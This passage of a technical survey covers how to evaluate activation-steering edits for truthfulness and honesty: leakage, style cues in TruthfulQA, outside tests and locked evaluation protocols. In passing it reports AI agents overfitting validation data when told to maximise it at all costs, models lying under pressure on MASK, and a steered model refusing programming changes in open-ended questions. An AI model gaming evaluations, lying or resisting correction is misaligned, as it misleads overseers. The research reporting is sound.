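No practical mechanism can accurately answer an unlimited number of arbitrary adaptive queries. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can answer slightly more than $n^3$ such queries from $n$ examples. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to the order of $n^2$. Efficient private mechanisms can already answer nearly that many, so in general they can't be improved much.

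Both proofs describe an analyst who recovers the hidden examples from the answers. The analyst uses a fingerprinting code, a tool for tracing pirated films to the customers who leaked them. Accurate answers to a series of carefully designed queries identify one hidden example, much as marks in a pirated copy identify the customer. The analyst leaves that example out of later queries and repeats the process. Encryption hides the parts of each query that concern examples outside the sample, so the mechanism can't use them to give accurate answers without identifying a hidden example. An analyst who knows nearly all the hidden examples can easily write a query for which those examples give a badly wrong answer.

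These results have little direct bearing on steering experiments. The analyst in the proofs knows the distribution the data came from and designs every query to expose the sample. Also, $408^2$ is about 166,000, far more edits than a typical project tests, and the proofs establish only how the limit grows with $n$, not its exact value for 408 questions. The Ladder avoids these limits because it has to keep only the best score accurate.

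### What a deployment needs

Nobody appears to have used Thresholdout or the Ladder to evaluate activation edits. The closest example of real use involves AI agents that do machine-learning research. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Claude-based agents developed models for eight tasks, including language modelling and reward modelling. Under a variant of the Ladder, the agents learned only whether each submission beat the previous best, and they did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The experiment allowed up to 50 submissions and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin was 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With 408 questions, the same formula gives 8.3 and 16.5 points.

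That experiment also shows why the questions have to stay private. The software kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace, and the agents could use them only through an evaluation program. In a separate test, agents could read the validation data and were told to maximize the validation result at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data.

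For activation edits, the curator would have to run the model, because researchers can't generate answers to questions they can't see. Researchers would submit the vectors, attention heads, edit strength and prompt, and the curator would return only the mechanism's output. Releasing the model's written answers or the grade for each question would bypass the protection.

The curator also has to log every query, including test runs and failed submissions, and count them all against the same limits. For Thresholdout, the training and holdout questions should come from a random split of one collection, with the same prompt and judge for both. Otherwise an ordinary difference in difficulty would look like overfitting. The curator should check for near-duplicates too, because differential privacy protects one question at a time. If two holdout questions are nearly identical, the effective $\varepsilon$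 for the information they share is twice as large.

TruthfulQA can't meet these conditions, because anyone can compute exact scores from its public answers without going through a curator. A laboratory could still put half the questions behind a script that logs each query and returns scores by the Ladder's rule. This would discourage its staff from tuning on that half during a project, but the formal guarantee wouldn't cover what they already knew about the questions.

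## Testing on questions from outside the benchmark

A clean split or a private holdout protects against the reuse of particular questions, but not against patterns that all the questions share. *DISCO* (2025), which introduces a steering method, divides a revised version of TruthfulQA into 376 training, 171 validation and 243 test questions. TruthfulQA's creators wrote all of these questions and their answers. If they tended to phrase true answers differently from false ones, an edit fitted to the training questions can pick up that phrasing and raise the model's score on the test questions.

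A small extension of the earlier formula for fitted directions shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose the average difference between the activations for true and false answers is $t + s$, where $t$ reflects truth and $s$ reflects style, and the two vectors are at right angles. An edit fitted on many questions then separates new pairs of answers by an expected

$$|t|^2 + |s|^2 \ \text{(same style)}, \qquad |t|^2 \ \text{(no style difference)}, \qquad |t|^2 - |s|^2 \ \text{(reversed style)}$$

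The advantage an edit has on its own training questions shrinks as the number of those questions grows. The advantage it gets from fitting the benchmark's style stays the same size, and only testing on questions written in a different style can reveal it.

### Surface cues in the reference answers

In *Judging by the Cover* (September 2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues measured how well an answer's style predicts whether it is true. They took 790 TruthfulQA questions, each with one true and one false answer, and computed six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length, and its variety of words. A simple classifier that used only these features, and not the question, labelled 68.9% of held-out answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Both answers to each question stayed in the same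 fold.

Most of the signal comes from negation. True answers open with a negation 25% of the time, compared with 6% for false ones. Labeling an answer true only if it opens with a negation would therefore give 59.5% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations.

Some of this is legitimate, as Namjoo and colleagues point out, because the right response to a misconception is often to deny it. But an edit that only made a model say "no" more often would also raise its TruthfulQA score. An evaluator can check for this by scoring questions whose true answer is a denial separately from the rest. If the gain disappears on the rest, the edit is probably just making the model deny things more often.

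A further experiment suggests that truth probes pick up these cues. Namjoo and colleagues used TruthfulQA's answers to train linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine language and text-embedding models, much as ITI trains its probes. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the style reversed, so that the false answers were longer, hedged more and opened with negations. Five of the nine did worse than guessing, and the one built on Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time. On another 131 pairs written without regard to style, the nine scored between 53% and 68%. Because the experiment tested classifiers, it doesn't show how much of an edit's gain in written answers comes from style.

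### Revised and cleaned versions of TruthfulQA

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), an earlier critique of the original multiple-choice format, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without using the question. The tree eliminates any answer that implies another option, since only one can be correct, and looks for the odd one out. For example, if two options say in slightly different words that a song is about marijuana, neither can be the single right answer.

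The benchmark's creators saw a draft and responded in January 2025 with the binary version. They chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, resemble the true answer in length and format. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they argue that old scores are probably still valid because nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list. This is weak evidence because guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 22% with the longer list. The high correlation between models' scores on the two versions is more convincing, although general ability could raise scores on both.

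TurnTrout's tricks only work when all the options are visible at once, so they don't affect ITI's multiple-choice results, for which Li and colleagues computed the probability of each answer separately. Negation can still affect those results, because an edit can make negated answers more probable even when each is scored separately. The six-feature audit used the revised, binary version of the benchmark, so the revision didn't remove these cues. Namjoo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which a small language model, trained on the answer options alone, reached 83% on the revised benchmark. Part of that score may reflect knowledge rather than these cues, because a reader can often judge a complete statement without the question.

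To reduce the cues, Namjoo and colleagues developed a procedure called Audit-Prune:

1. Fit the six-feature classifier and score every pair by how strongly its cues favour the true answer in the way the classifier exploits.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier, and repeat until the AUC is at most 0.53.
3. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that keep the AUC within this limit.

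In symbols, the score of pair $i$ is

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

where $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight on feature $f$, $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the standardized difference in that feature between the pair's true and false answers, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference over all pairs. The last factor counts a feature only if the pair leans the same way as the dataset.

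The classifier's accuracy is 52.2% and its AUC is 0.528 on the 476 pairs kept in the cleaned version, TruthfulQA-476. Training on the cleaned pairs significantly improved five of the nine model-based classifiers on the reversed-style test. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance. None of the nine changed significantly on the natural-style test.

The cleaned set may still contain style cues despite its low AUC. Audit-Prune used the same AUC to decide which pairs to keep, so the low value is partly a result of selection. A classifier trained on only the six features of the cleaned pairs still got all 131 reversed-style pairs wrong, which suggests that a weak cue remains. Other features could also leak, and the cleaned questions are as likely as the originals to have appeared in a model's training data. The cleaned set is also less sensitive because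 it is smaller. If an edit changes 20% of the grades, the smallest gain that can be reliably detected is about 5.7 points with its 476 questions, compared with 4.4 with the full benchmark.

Other datasets can have stronger style cues. The same audit gave an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3, and 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark. An evaluator who used either as an outside test could replace one style cue with a stronger one. The AUC was only 0.525 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 0.509 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

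### The dispute over zero-shot comparisons

Researchers have disagreed about whether ITI should be compared with methods that learn nothing from TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues call a test zero-shot if it involves no training of the model's weights and no TruthfulQA examples in the prompt. Their original baselines were "true zero-shot", which also rules out any tuning on the benchmark. ITI arguably meets the first definition literally, but not the second.

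*Representation Engineering* (2023) presents several alternatives. One derives a steering vector from prompts that ask for truthful or untruthful answers, and avoids TruthfulQA data by using general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. It raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's score on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice task from 35.9% to 42.4%. The best method runs each input with both kinds of prompt to compute a new vector for it. This method reached 54.0% but needed over three times as much computation.

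Someone outside the team relayed a comment from Andy Zou, who worked on these methods, explaining why the team had not compared them with ITI. Zou said that ITI is supervised and uses TruthfulQA questions for training and validation, which breaks the true zero-shot rule. Zou also said that the team had tried ITI's released LLaMA-2 model and that it did worse than their own methods.

Li and colleagues report two kinds of evidence relevant to Zou's objection. In their two-fold test, they did not use the scored questions to find directions. They also tested the edit, unchanged, on three other datasets, and they call this second experiment true zero-shot, which is fair for those datasets. Zou's objection is also correct, but it applies to a different experiment, the one that produced the TruthfulQA scores.

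| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| ITI against the unedited model, on held-out TruthfulQA questions | Whether an edit fitted on some of the benchmark works on the rest |
| *Representation Engineering* against the unedited model, on TruthfulQA | Whether an edit works there without the benchmark's labels |
| ITI against the unedited model, on other datasets | Whether what the edit learned from TruthfulQA helps elsewhere |
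| ITI's TruthfulQA score against that of *Representation Engineering* | The combined effect of a different method and access to labels |

A fair comparison of the two methods would fit both on the same outside data, choose their settings there, and test both on TruthfulQA. The true zero-shot rule applies to layers and strength as well as directions, so using Alpaca for the vectors isn't enough.

*Representation Engineering* also gives some evidence that truth directions aren't purely a product of TruthfulQA's style. Directions fitted on 50 science questions from ARC-Challenge, with the layer chosen on another 25, identified the true option for 49.6% of TruthfulQA questions on the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 35.9% for ordinary scoring. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65.9% and 29.9%. These results measure how well the directions identify true answers, not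 whether steering along them improves what the model writes.

### Results on other datasets

All the edits in the table were derived from TruthfulQA, and most tests of whether they transfer to other questions use multiple choice. Li and colleagues used Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and asked GPT-4 to write a plausible false answer for each true one. They also used MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. Zhang and colleagues later tested ITI and TruthX on a newer model and added FACTOR, in which a model has to pick the correct continuation of a passage.

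| Dataset | Model | Unedited | ITI | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | LLaMA-7B | 46.6 | 51.3 | – |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-7B | 89.6 | 91.1 | – |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 35.71 | 40.16 | – |
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 54.90 | 57.83 | 59.60 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 66.75 | 65.95 | 66.79 |
| FACTOR news | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 64.67 | 53.28 | 65.83 |
| FACTOR expert | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 64.83 | 51.69 | 65.25 |
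| FACTOR wiki | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.95 | 43.82 | 57.18 |

The LLaMA-7B results are encouraging for ITI. Its gains of 4.7 points on Natural Questions and 4.5 on MMLU are larger than its 3.1-point gain on TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice track. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the Natural Questions gain, which would be more than six standard errors if all 3,610 questions were used and 20% of grades changed. Still, the edited model's 51.3% on Natural Questions is barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. GPT-4's false answers may also have a recognizable style. These tests also don't cover written answers, where ITI made its largest gains on TruthfulQA.

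ITI did much worse on FACTOR, losing 11 to 13 points. The cause may be the released version of ITI that Zhang and colleagues used, rather than the truthful directions. If that version stored its edit in the model's bias terms, the edit also acted on the passage before the continuation. Rerunning FACTOR with the edit applied only to the continuation would show how much this affected the score.

TruthX raised the same model's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA by 19.6 points, but the gains were 4.7 points on Natural Questions, almost nothing on TriviaQA, and between 0.2 and 1.2 on the FACTOR sets. Leakage isn't the only possible explanation for the gap. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions that a model may be able to recognize, whereas trivia often depends on facts it never learned, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TruthX can't add knowledge. Still, these results show that a large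 TruthfulQA gain is a poor predictor of gains in factual accuracy generally.

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that a classifier and steering vectors fitted on TruthfulQA beat both the unedited model and ITI on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It concludes that the vectors capture general features of real-world truth. Two question-answering datasets in the same multiple-choice format are weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially given ITI's losses on FACTOR.

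A method may also fail to transfer to other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models and found that many models didn't improve. They used TruthfulQA to test DoLa, which contrasts a model's predictions at different layers and doesn't edit activations. Over ten models, DoLa raised the original multiple-choice score of two, left five unchanged and lowered three, even though they picked the highest-scoring settings for each model. With DoLa, Pythia gained 3 points on TruthfulQA but lost 3 on FACTOR. The other two methods, which do insert vectors into activations, also had highly variable results on tasks such as translation and finding antonyms. The study didn't include ITI or TruthX, but its results are a good reason to test an edit on several model families.

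### Tests of honesty

None of the datasets discussed so far checks whether a model says what it believes. MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, checks this by first giving the model a reason to lie about a fact, such as a request for a misleading press statement. It then uses several neutral prompts with direct questions about the same fact to establish what the model consistently believes. The model has lied if its answer under pressure contradicts that belief, even if the belief is wrong.

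Across 27 models tested on MASK, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A model that dodges the question under pressure hasn't lied by MASK's definition, so an edit can improve the honesty score by making the model evasive. Evaluators should report evasions separately, much as TruthfulQA reports informativeness.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* tests steering on MASK. The steering vectors come from prompts that tell the model to act honestly or dishonestly, and the edit is strongest in the middle layers and weakens towards the first and last layers. Honesty rose on all seven models, by 6.5 to 17.2 points. The biggest gain was on Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.8% to 38.0%.

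The researchers reserved 25% of MASK for choosing settings but reported the average over the entire benchmark, so a quarter of the scored examples had already influenced the edit. By the earlier formula for partial overlap, scores on that quarter would have to be inflated by 26 points to account for even the smallest gain. Leakage alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, though scoring the other 75% separately would remove the doubt. The experiment shows that steering can improve honesty on MASK, but not that an edit fitted on TruthfulQA would do so.

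In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they evidently have some of the knowledge they conceal. The team tuned each technique on 10 questions and tested only its best configuration on another 90. For steering, they used the 10 questions to choose the layer and strength of a vector fitted on unrelated examples of honest and dishonest instructions.

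The techniques that most reliably made the two Qwen3 models more truthful were sampling without the usual chat format, putting example answers in the prompt, and training on general honesty data. Steering was not among them. The example answers were the model's own correct answers to 16 TruthfulQA questions, and the test questions came from a different set. But Casademunt and colleagues found that unrelated chat examples also increased honesty notably. Without that control, they could easily have credited the whole improvement to the truthful examples.

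### Overlap with pretraining data

Cross-validating the edit can't correct for TruthfulQA questions in the model's training data, because the model may have seen both halves of the benchmark before anyone fitted a direction. Namjoo and colleagues included a Pythia model whose training data predates the revised benchmark, but they say they can't fully separate contamination from ability.

Contamination could bias an edit's gain in either direction. If the model already gives correct answers from memory, the edit has less to improve. If the edit makes memorized answers easier to recall, the gain will be larger than on new questions.

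A newer model may also have seen older outside sets, such as Natural Questions (2019) and TriviaQA (2017), during training. These sets can still show whether an edit depends on TruthfulQA's style, but not whether it works on unfamiliar questions. Testing that requires questions written after the model's training data was collected, or questions that have stayed private, such as the 500 MASK examples that Ren and colleagues hold back.

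### How to run an outside test

1. Fix the edit. Save its vectors, heads or layers, strength and prompt, along with the code that applies them. Record which questions informed each choice.
2. Choose the outside sets before seeing any of their scores. Include new questions about misconceptions, ordinary factual questions and, if the claim is about honesty, a test such as MASK. Write down the main score for each set and the smallest gain that would matter.
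3. Check the sets for overlap with TruthfulQA, including paraphrases and shared reference answers, and remove any matches. If the model's training data is public, search it for the questions too. Otherwise, compare the date of each set with the end of the model's training data.
4. Run the six-feature audit on any set that pairs true and false answers.
5. Run the edited and unedited models with the same prompt and scoring rule. Don't adjust the strength, even if it looks wrong for the new questions, because that would turn the outside set into validation data.
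6. Report every set, with paired intervals and any rise in refusals or evasions.

The choice of question sets matters because each can miss a different problem. The replica of TruthfulQA's misconceptions category by Haimes and colleagues closely imitates the original, so it can expose overfitting to particular questions but probably not to their style. Trivia questions are more likely to expose overfitting to style, but they also test a different skill.

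Reporting every set prevents another form of selection bias. If a useless edit is tested on five independent sets, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain at the usual 5% level is about 12%. Reporting only that set would make the edit appear to transfer.

A weak result can also mean that the outside set leaves little room for any edit to help. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. The size of the effect depended mainly on the dataset where the researchers applied a vector, and much less on the dataset they fitted it on. Vectors from every dataset they tried worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and GPQA was the only dataset where steering worked consistently for Qwen-3.5 9B.

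An evaluator can check for this by fitting a second edit, only for comparison, on part of the outside set and testing both edits on the rest. If the second edit gains 5 points and the TruthfulQA edit gains 4, most of the achievable benefit has transferred. If the TruthfulQA edit gains nothing while the second edit gains 5, it has failed to transfer. If neither gains anything, the evaluator can't use the set to tell a general edit from one that works only on TruthfulQA.

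## A complete evaluation protocol, and how to audit a published result

Clean splits and outside tests protect a score from leakage only if the researcher stops changing the edit after seeing the results. An evaluation therefore has to follow a fixed order, and readers need evidence that it did, most of which fits in a few small files.

### The plan in order

The plan below covers one edit to one model, with half of TruthfulQA held out as the test set. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes its hash.

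| Step | What the experimenter does | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Writes down the model, the main score, the smallest gain that matters and the largest acceptable loss of informativeness | `claim.md`, dated before any edited answer exists |
| 2. Freeze the splits | Assigns each question, along with its near-duplicates, to fitting, tuning or testing | `splits.csv`, with the full text of every question |
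| 3. Name the configurations | Lists every configuration to try, for the edit and for the baselines | `configs.csv` and its number of rows |
| 4. Tune | Scores the listed configurations on the tuning questions | `tuning_log.csv`, with crashed runs included and no test questions |
| 5. Lock the edit | Hashes the vectors, prompt, judge settings and scoring script | `lock.sha256`, with a public timestamp |
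| 6. Score once | Runs the edited model, the unedited model and the baselines on the test half | `test_grades.csv`, with every model's grade for each question |
| 7. Run the outside tests | Uses the same locked files on other datasets | `outside_grades.csv`, with the same hashes |
| 8. Publish | Releases all these files, the written answers and the ledger of which questions informed each decision | A public archive |

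In step 1, the experimenter should also check that the test can detect the smallest gain that matters. With 408 questions, the smallest gain it can detect is about 6.2 points if the edit changes a fifth of the grades.

The full text in step 2 also shows which version of TruthfulQA the team used. The official file now leaves out 27 of the original questions. Namjoo and colleagues explain that these questions have no suitable false answer for the binary format.

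The commands for freezing, locking and scoring are short:

```
git add claim.md splits.csv configs.csv
git commit -m "Freeze claim, splits and configurations"
git push

# tune on the tuning questions, then:
sha256sum edit.pt prompt.txt judge.json score.py splits.csv > lock.sha256
git add lock.sha256 tuning_log.csv
git commit -m "Lock the edit"
git push

# final test:
test ! -e test_grades.csv && sha256sum -c lock.sha256 && python score.py
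```

The last line runs the scoring script only if no test results exist yet and every locked file is unchanged. This prevents accidents, but someone determined to cheat could delete the results and start again. With nested cross-validation, the edits don't exist before the final run, so the experimenter instead hashes the list of folds and the code that builds and chooses the edits.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) is a good example of step 7. The researchers tested honesty vectors for Llama-3.3-70B on their own scenarios, then ran MASK without changing the settings. Honesty rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the steering method. Anyone choosing several outside sets should check that they don't overlap. According to Namjoo and colleagues, for example, 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples are copied from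 HaluEval QA.

### What makes a lock believable

Several 2026 experiments outside honesty research show how to lock an evaluation plan before testing. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, froze a separate plan for each model before obtaining any held-out results for that model. It committed each plan together with the held-out data and a numeric pass mark for each main prediction. It used lessons from earlier models to set later pass marks. If a team did this with an honesty edit and reused the same test questions for every model, the later plans would no longer be independent of the test set.

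Software can enforce the rule that the plan comes before the test. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models of fluids, the code opened a sealed dataset only if the researchers had committed the plan and not changed it since. They opened each held-out set once and did not use it for later tests.

The lock should cover the baselines too, or the experimenter can weaken them later. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) hashed every baseline command along with its own system, the data and the scorer. It then reported that its first hypothesis failed on one dataset and held on another.

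A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not when it was written. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges this problem, since its freeze time appears only in a private repository. Pushing the hash to a public host on the day of the lock gives better evidence of the date. Readers should then be able to download the tagged version and recompute the hash, as they can with *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026).

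### SteerCheck, a locked evaluation in practice

A locked test can show that an edit raised a score, but a vector unrelated to truth might have raised it just as much. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested for this under strict rules. The edit it tested was meant to make a model stick to the truth instead of agreeing with a mistaken user. It used contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the activation differences between paired examples and adds the result at one layer.

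Before they saw the relevant outputs, they froze the pass thresholds, the number of random comparison directions, and the rules for opening data and for stopping. They also hashed each direction before opening the confirmation data.

The strength of the edit never depended on the behaviour they were testing. Luo and colleagues set it by measuring how much the edit disturbed the model on neutral prompts. The measure was the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical:

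$$\kappa = E_{x}\left[\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{cv}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a neutral prompt, $p$ gives the unedited model's probabilities for the text that follows, and $p_{cv}$ gives them after adding direction $v$ at strength $c$. For every direction, real or random, they searched for the strength that brought $\kappa$ to between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. Matching vector lengths instead would have been less fair, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. For an honesty edit, this method prevents one kind of leakage, since no labelled question influences the strength. However, the chosen strength may not be the most effective one.

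The edit had to beat three families of random directions, with 320 in each:

- Isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere in activation space.
- PCA-subspace directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized directions come from the same pairs as the real edit, but a coin toss decides whether to reverse each pair before averaging.

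To pass, the edit needed a larger average effect than each of three families of directions, and a larger effect on its weakest examples, measured by the seventh-lowest of 128 effects. Both differences had to be significant at the 1% level after correcting for the three families tested. No edit could have passed in an initial run with 100 directions per family, because the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 3%.

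On Qwen3-14B, the edit raised the score for the truthful choice by an average of 4.23 (in logits, the model's raw scores).

| Random family | 95th percentile of its effects | Directions at least as good as the edit | Corrected p-value | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| PCA-subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Fail |

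The edit failed the weakest-examples test against all three families. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how often a good edit would pass that test, so this failure is weak evidence that the edit doesn't work. In a later experiment, a vector for continuing English text in French passed the full set of tests on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so passing is at least possible.

#### Alignment leakage

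Luo and colleagues then examined why the sign-randomized directions did so well. Reversing pairs at random should make the truth-related differences cancel, and their average does become much shorter. But scaling that average to match the KL divergence magnifies whatever is left. If most pairs differ along the same line, the remainder also lies largely along that line, pointing either the same way as the edit or the opposite way.

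They measured this with the cosine between each random direction and the edit, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A quarter of the sign-randomized directions had a cosine above 0.5, and the four that beat the edit all had cosines above 0.8, so they were close copies of it. Collecting more pairs wouldn't help much, because each random direction's component along the edit shrinks at the same rate as its total length, which leaves the cosine about the same.

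Luo and colleagues use the term "alignment leakage" for the case where the random control vectors retain part of the edit's direction. This makes the controls harder to beat, so it tends to make the edit look worse, whereas test-set leakage tends to make it look better. Alignment leakage can occur without any use of the test questions, so better data splits can't remove it. The remedy is to report the cosines between the random vectors and the edit's direction along with the p-value. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, and they kept their original verdict that the edit had failed.

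The isotropic comparison has the opposite weakness. Isotropic directions were almost unrelated to the edit but produced 26.5% of its effect on average, and directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73%. Beating isotropic directions therefore doesn't show that the exact direction matters.

#### Transfer, human grading and failed runs

Luo and colleagues next built edits for three models from a new set of factual claims and tested the edits on 1,024 other claims. The average score for the truthful choice rose on Qwen3-14B but fell on Gemma-3-27B, and accuracy didn't improve reliably on any of the three models.

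Another test paired each of 64 facts with a mistaken user and a correct one. Two models and two scoring methods gave four results. The edit improved the response to the mistaken user in all four, but in three it made the response to the correct user worse than the limit fixed in advance allowed. The edit may therefore have made the models more likely to disagree, rather than better at correcting mistakes. If the test had included only mistaken users, all four results would have looked like successes.

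Three people also rated written answers. With the edit, DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave mistaken users the correct fact 17.2 percentage points more often, while Qwen3-14B's change of 1.6 points was indistinguishable from zero. When compared with the human ratings, an automatic judge had a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight) of 0.56, well below the required 0.80. Luo and colleagues therefore treated the results that depended on the judge as exploratory.

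SteerCheck reports its failed and aborted runs, including an earlier study in which both expected effects came out reversed. It also discloses that someone broke one seal by reading a file, and that an analysis script was corrected after its output had been seen. These disclosures let readers decide which results to discount. SteerCheck is a good model for locking an evaluation, but its main evidence covers one behaviour, one type of edit and one layer per model.

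### What other designs catch and miss

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses each method's strength on separate calibration data, then keeps it fixed for every test. To pass, a method has to control the target behaviour, lose no more than 2 points of general ability, and keep at least 80% of its score under the worst change to the prompt. On a refusal task, none of eight combinations of model and method met the control requirement, and only CAA on Gemma-7B met the 80% requirement.

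That pass is misleading. In the hardest test, which encodes the question in Base64, the model's average probability of giving the target answer fell from 0.58 to 0.48. It kept 83% of its score but ended below the 0.50 expected from guessing between two answers. CAA on Llama-2-7B-Chat scored higher both before the change (0.77) and after it (0.51), but failed. Comparing the edited and unedited models under each change would avoid this problem.

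The method that Ding and colleagues call ITI also differs from the original, because it fits one classifier at a single layer instead of selecting attention heads. Im and Li (2025) use a similar version in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They choose each method's strength on a validation set and score the method on other questions, which is sound. However, neither paper's results apply directly to the original ITI.

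*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, which covers 23 methods and 15 measures, including fluency, mathematics, bias and TruthfulQA. It tests how well each method makes a model express a given concept and what side effects the method has. On two Gemma 2 models, no activation-steering method beat prompting at this without causing more side effects overall. For their tests of other languages and smaller training sets, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the full English evaluation set, which they acknowledge may favour the methods. The bias is probably small, because they usually tested each strength on about 5,000 answers.

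Multiple-choice tests can miss failures in ordinary conversation. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, show this with an edit meant to make a model accept changes to its programming. The edited model agreed to a change when it chose between two options, but refused when the question was open-ended. They recommend testing in realistic contexts, measuring the model's probabilities as well as its text, scoring different behaviours on a comparable scale, and comparing results with the unedited model.

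Pres and colleagues also tested likenneth's released LLaMA-2 model on 50 prompts from outside TruthfulQA. ITI made true continuations more likely and false ones less likely, which is some evidence that it transfers. But GPT-4 wrote the continuations, so the test doesn't show what the edited model would write itself.

*SALT* (Batra, Tillman and colleagues, 2025) provides a simple example of a clean split. It uses 15% of the data to build the edit, 15% to tune its strength and 70% to test it. The edit keeps private information out of a model's written reasoning, so the "leakage" in the paper's title is not test-set leakage. The test set of 2,912 examples is large enough to measure small effects. The same split of TruthfulQA would leave about 572 test questions, enough to detect a gain of about 5.2 points if the edit changed a fifth of the grades.

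| Design | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | An effect that random directions also produce | A prompt that works just as well |
| Ding and colleagues | Retuning for each test, and loss of general ability | Prompt changes that also defeat the unedited model |
| Yang and colleagues | Side effects, and edits that do worse than a prompt | Bias from choosing the strength on scored prompts |
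| Pres and colleagues | Multiple-choice gains that disappear in open questions | Tuning on the test questions |
| Batra and colleagues | Test examples used for fitting or tuning | Patterns shared by the whole dataset |

### Prompting with the same labelled questions

An edit fitted on labelled questions has an advantage over an unedited model that has seen none of them. A fairer baseline puts those questions and their true answers in the prompt. Li and colleagues used only 5% of the questions for this comparison because LLaMA-7B couldn't accept longer prompts. Their full results show how strong this baseline can be.

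| Method | True\*informative | True | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Examples in the prompt and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

Prompting and ITI made the model about equally truthful, but ITI made its answers less informative. Adding ITI to the prompt raised the main score by 1.9 points. These scores are averages of three runs, and ITI's score varied by about 5 points between runs in a related experiment, so we can't tell from this gain whether ITI improved on the prompt alone.

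To repeat the comparison today, an experimenter should give the prompt and the edit the same fitting questions and try the same number of configurations for each. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so the prompt can now include many more of the fitting questions. Any question quoted in the prompt must stay out of the test set. An edit that scores slightly lower may still be worth using because it takes up no space in the prompt, but the paper should then argue for it on that basis instead of claiming greater truthfulness.

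### Auditing an invented paper

Suppose a paper reports that a new edit raises a model's true\*informative score from 41% to 50% on all 817 questions, using two-fold cross-validation. An auditor lists what the paper discloses and puts an upper bound on the effect of each possible leak.

| Disclosure | Possible leak | Inflation of the 9-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Directions and head rankings come from the other half | None | 0 |
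| The reported configuration scored best of 20 on the same folds | Fold reuse | About 1.5 points on average, or 3.3 if the 20 scores were uncorrelated |
| Both models' prompts quote eight benchmark questions, which stay in the score | Answers visible in the prompt | At most 1.0 |
| The halves are random, with no check for duplicates | The auditor finds 24 questions with a near-duplicate in the other half | At most 2.9 |
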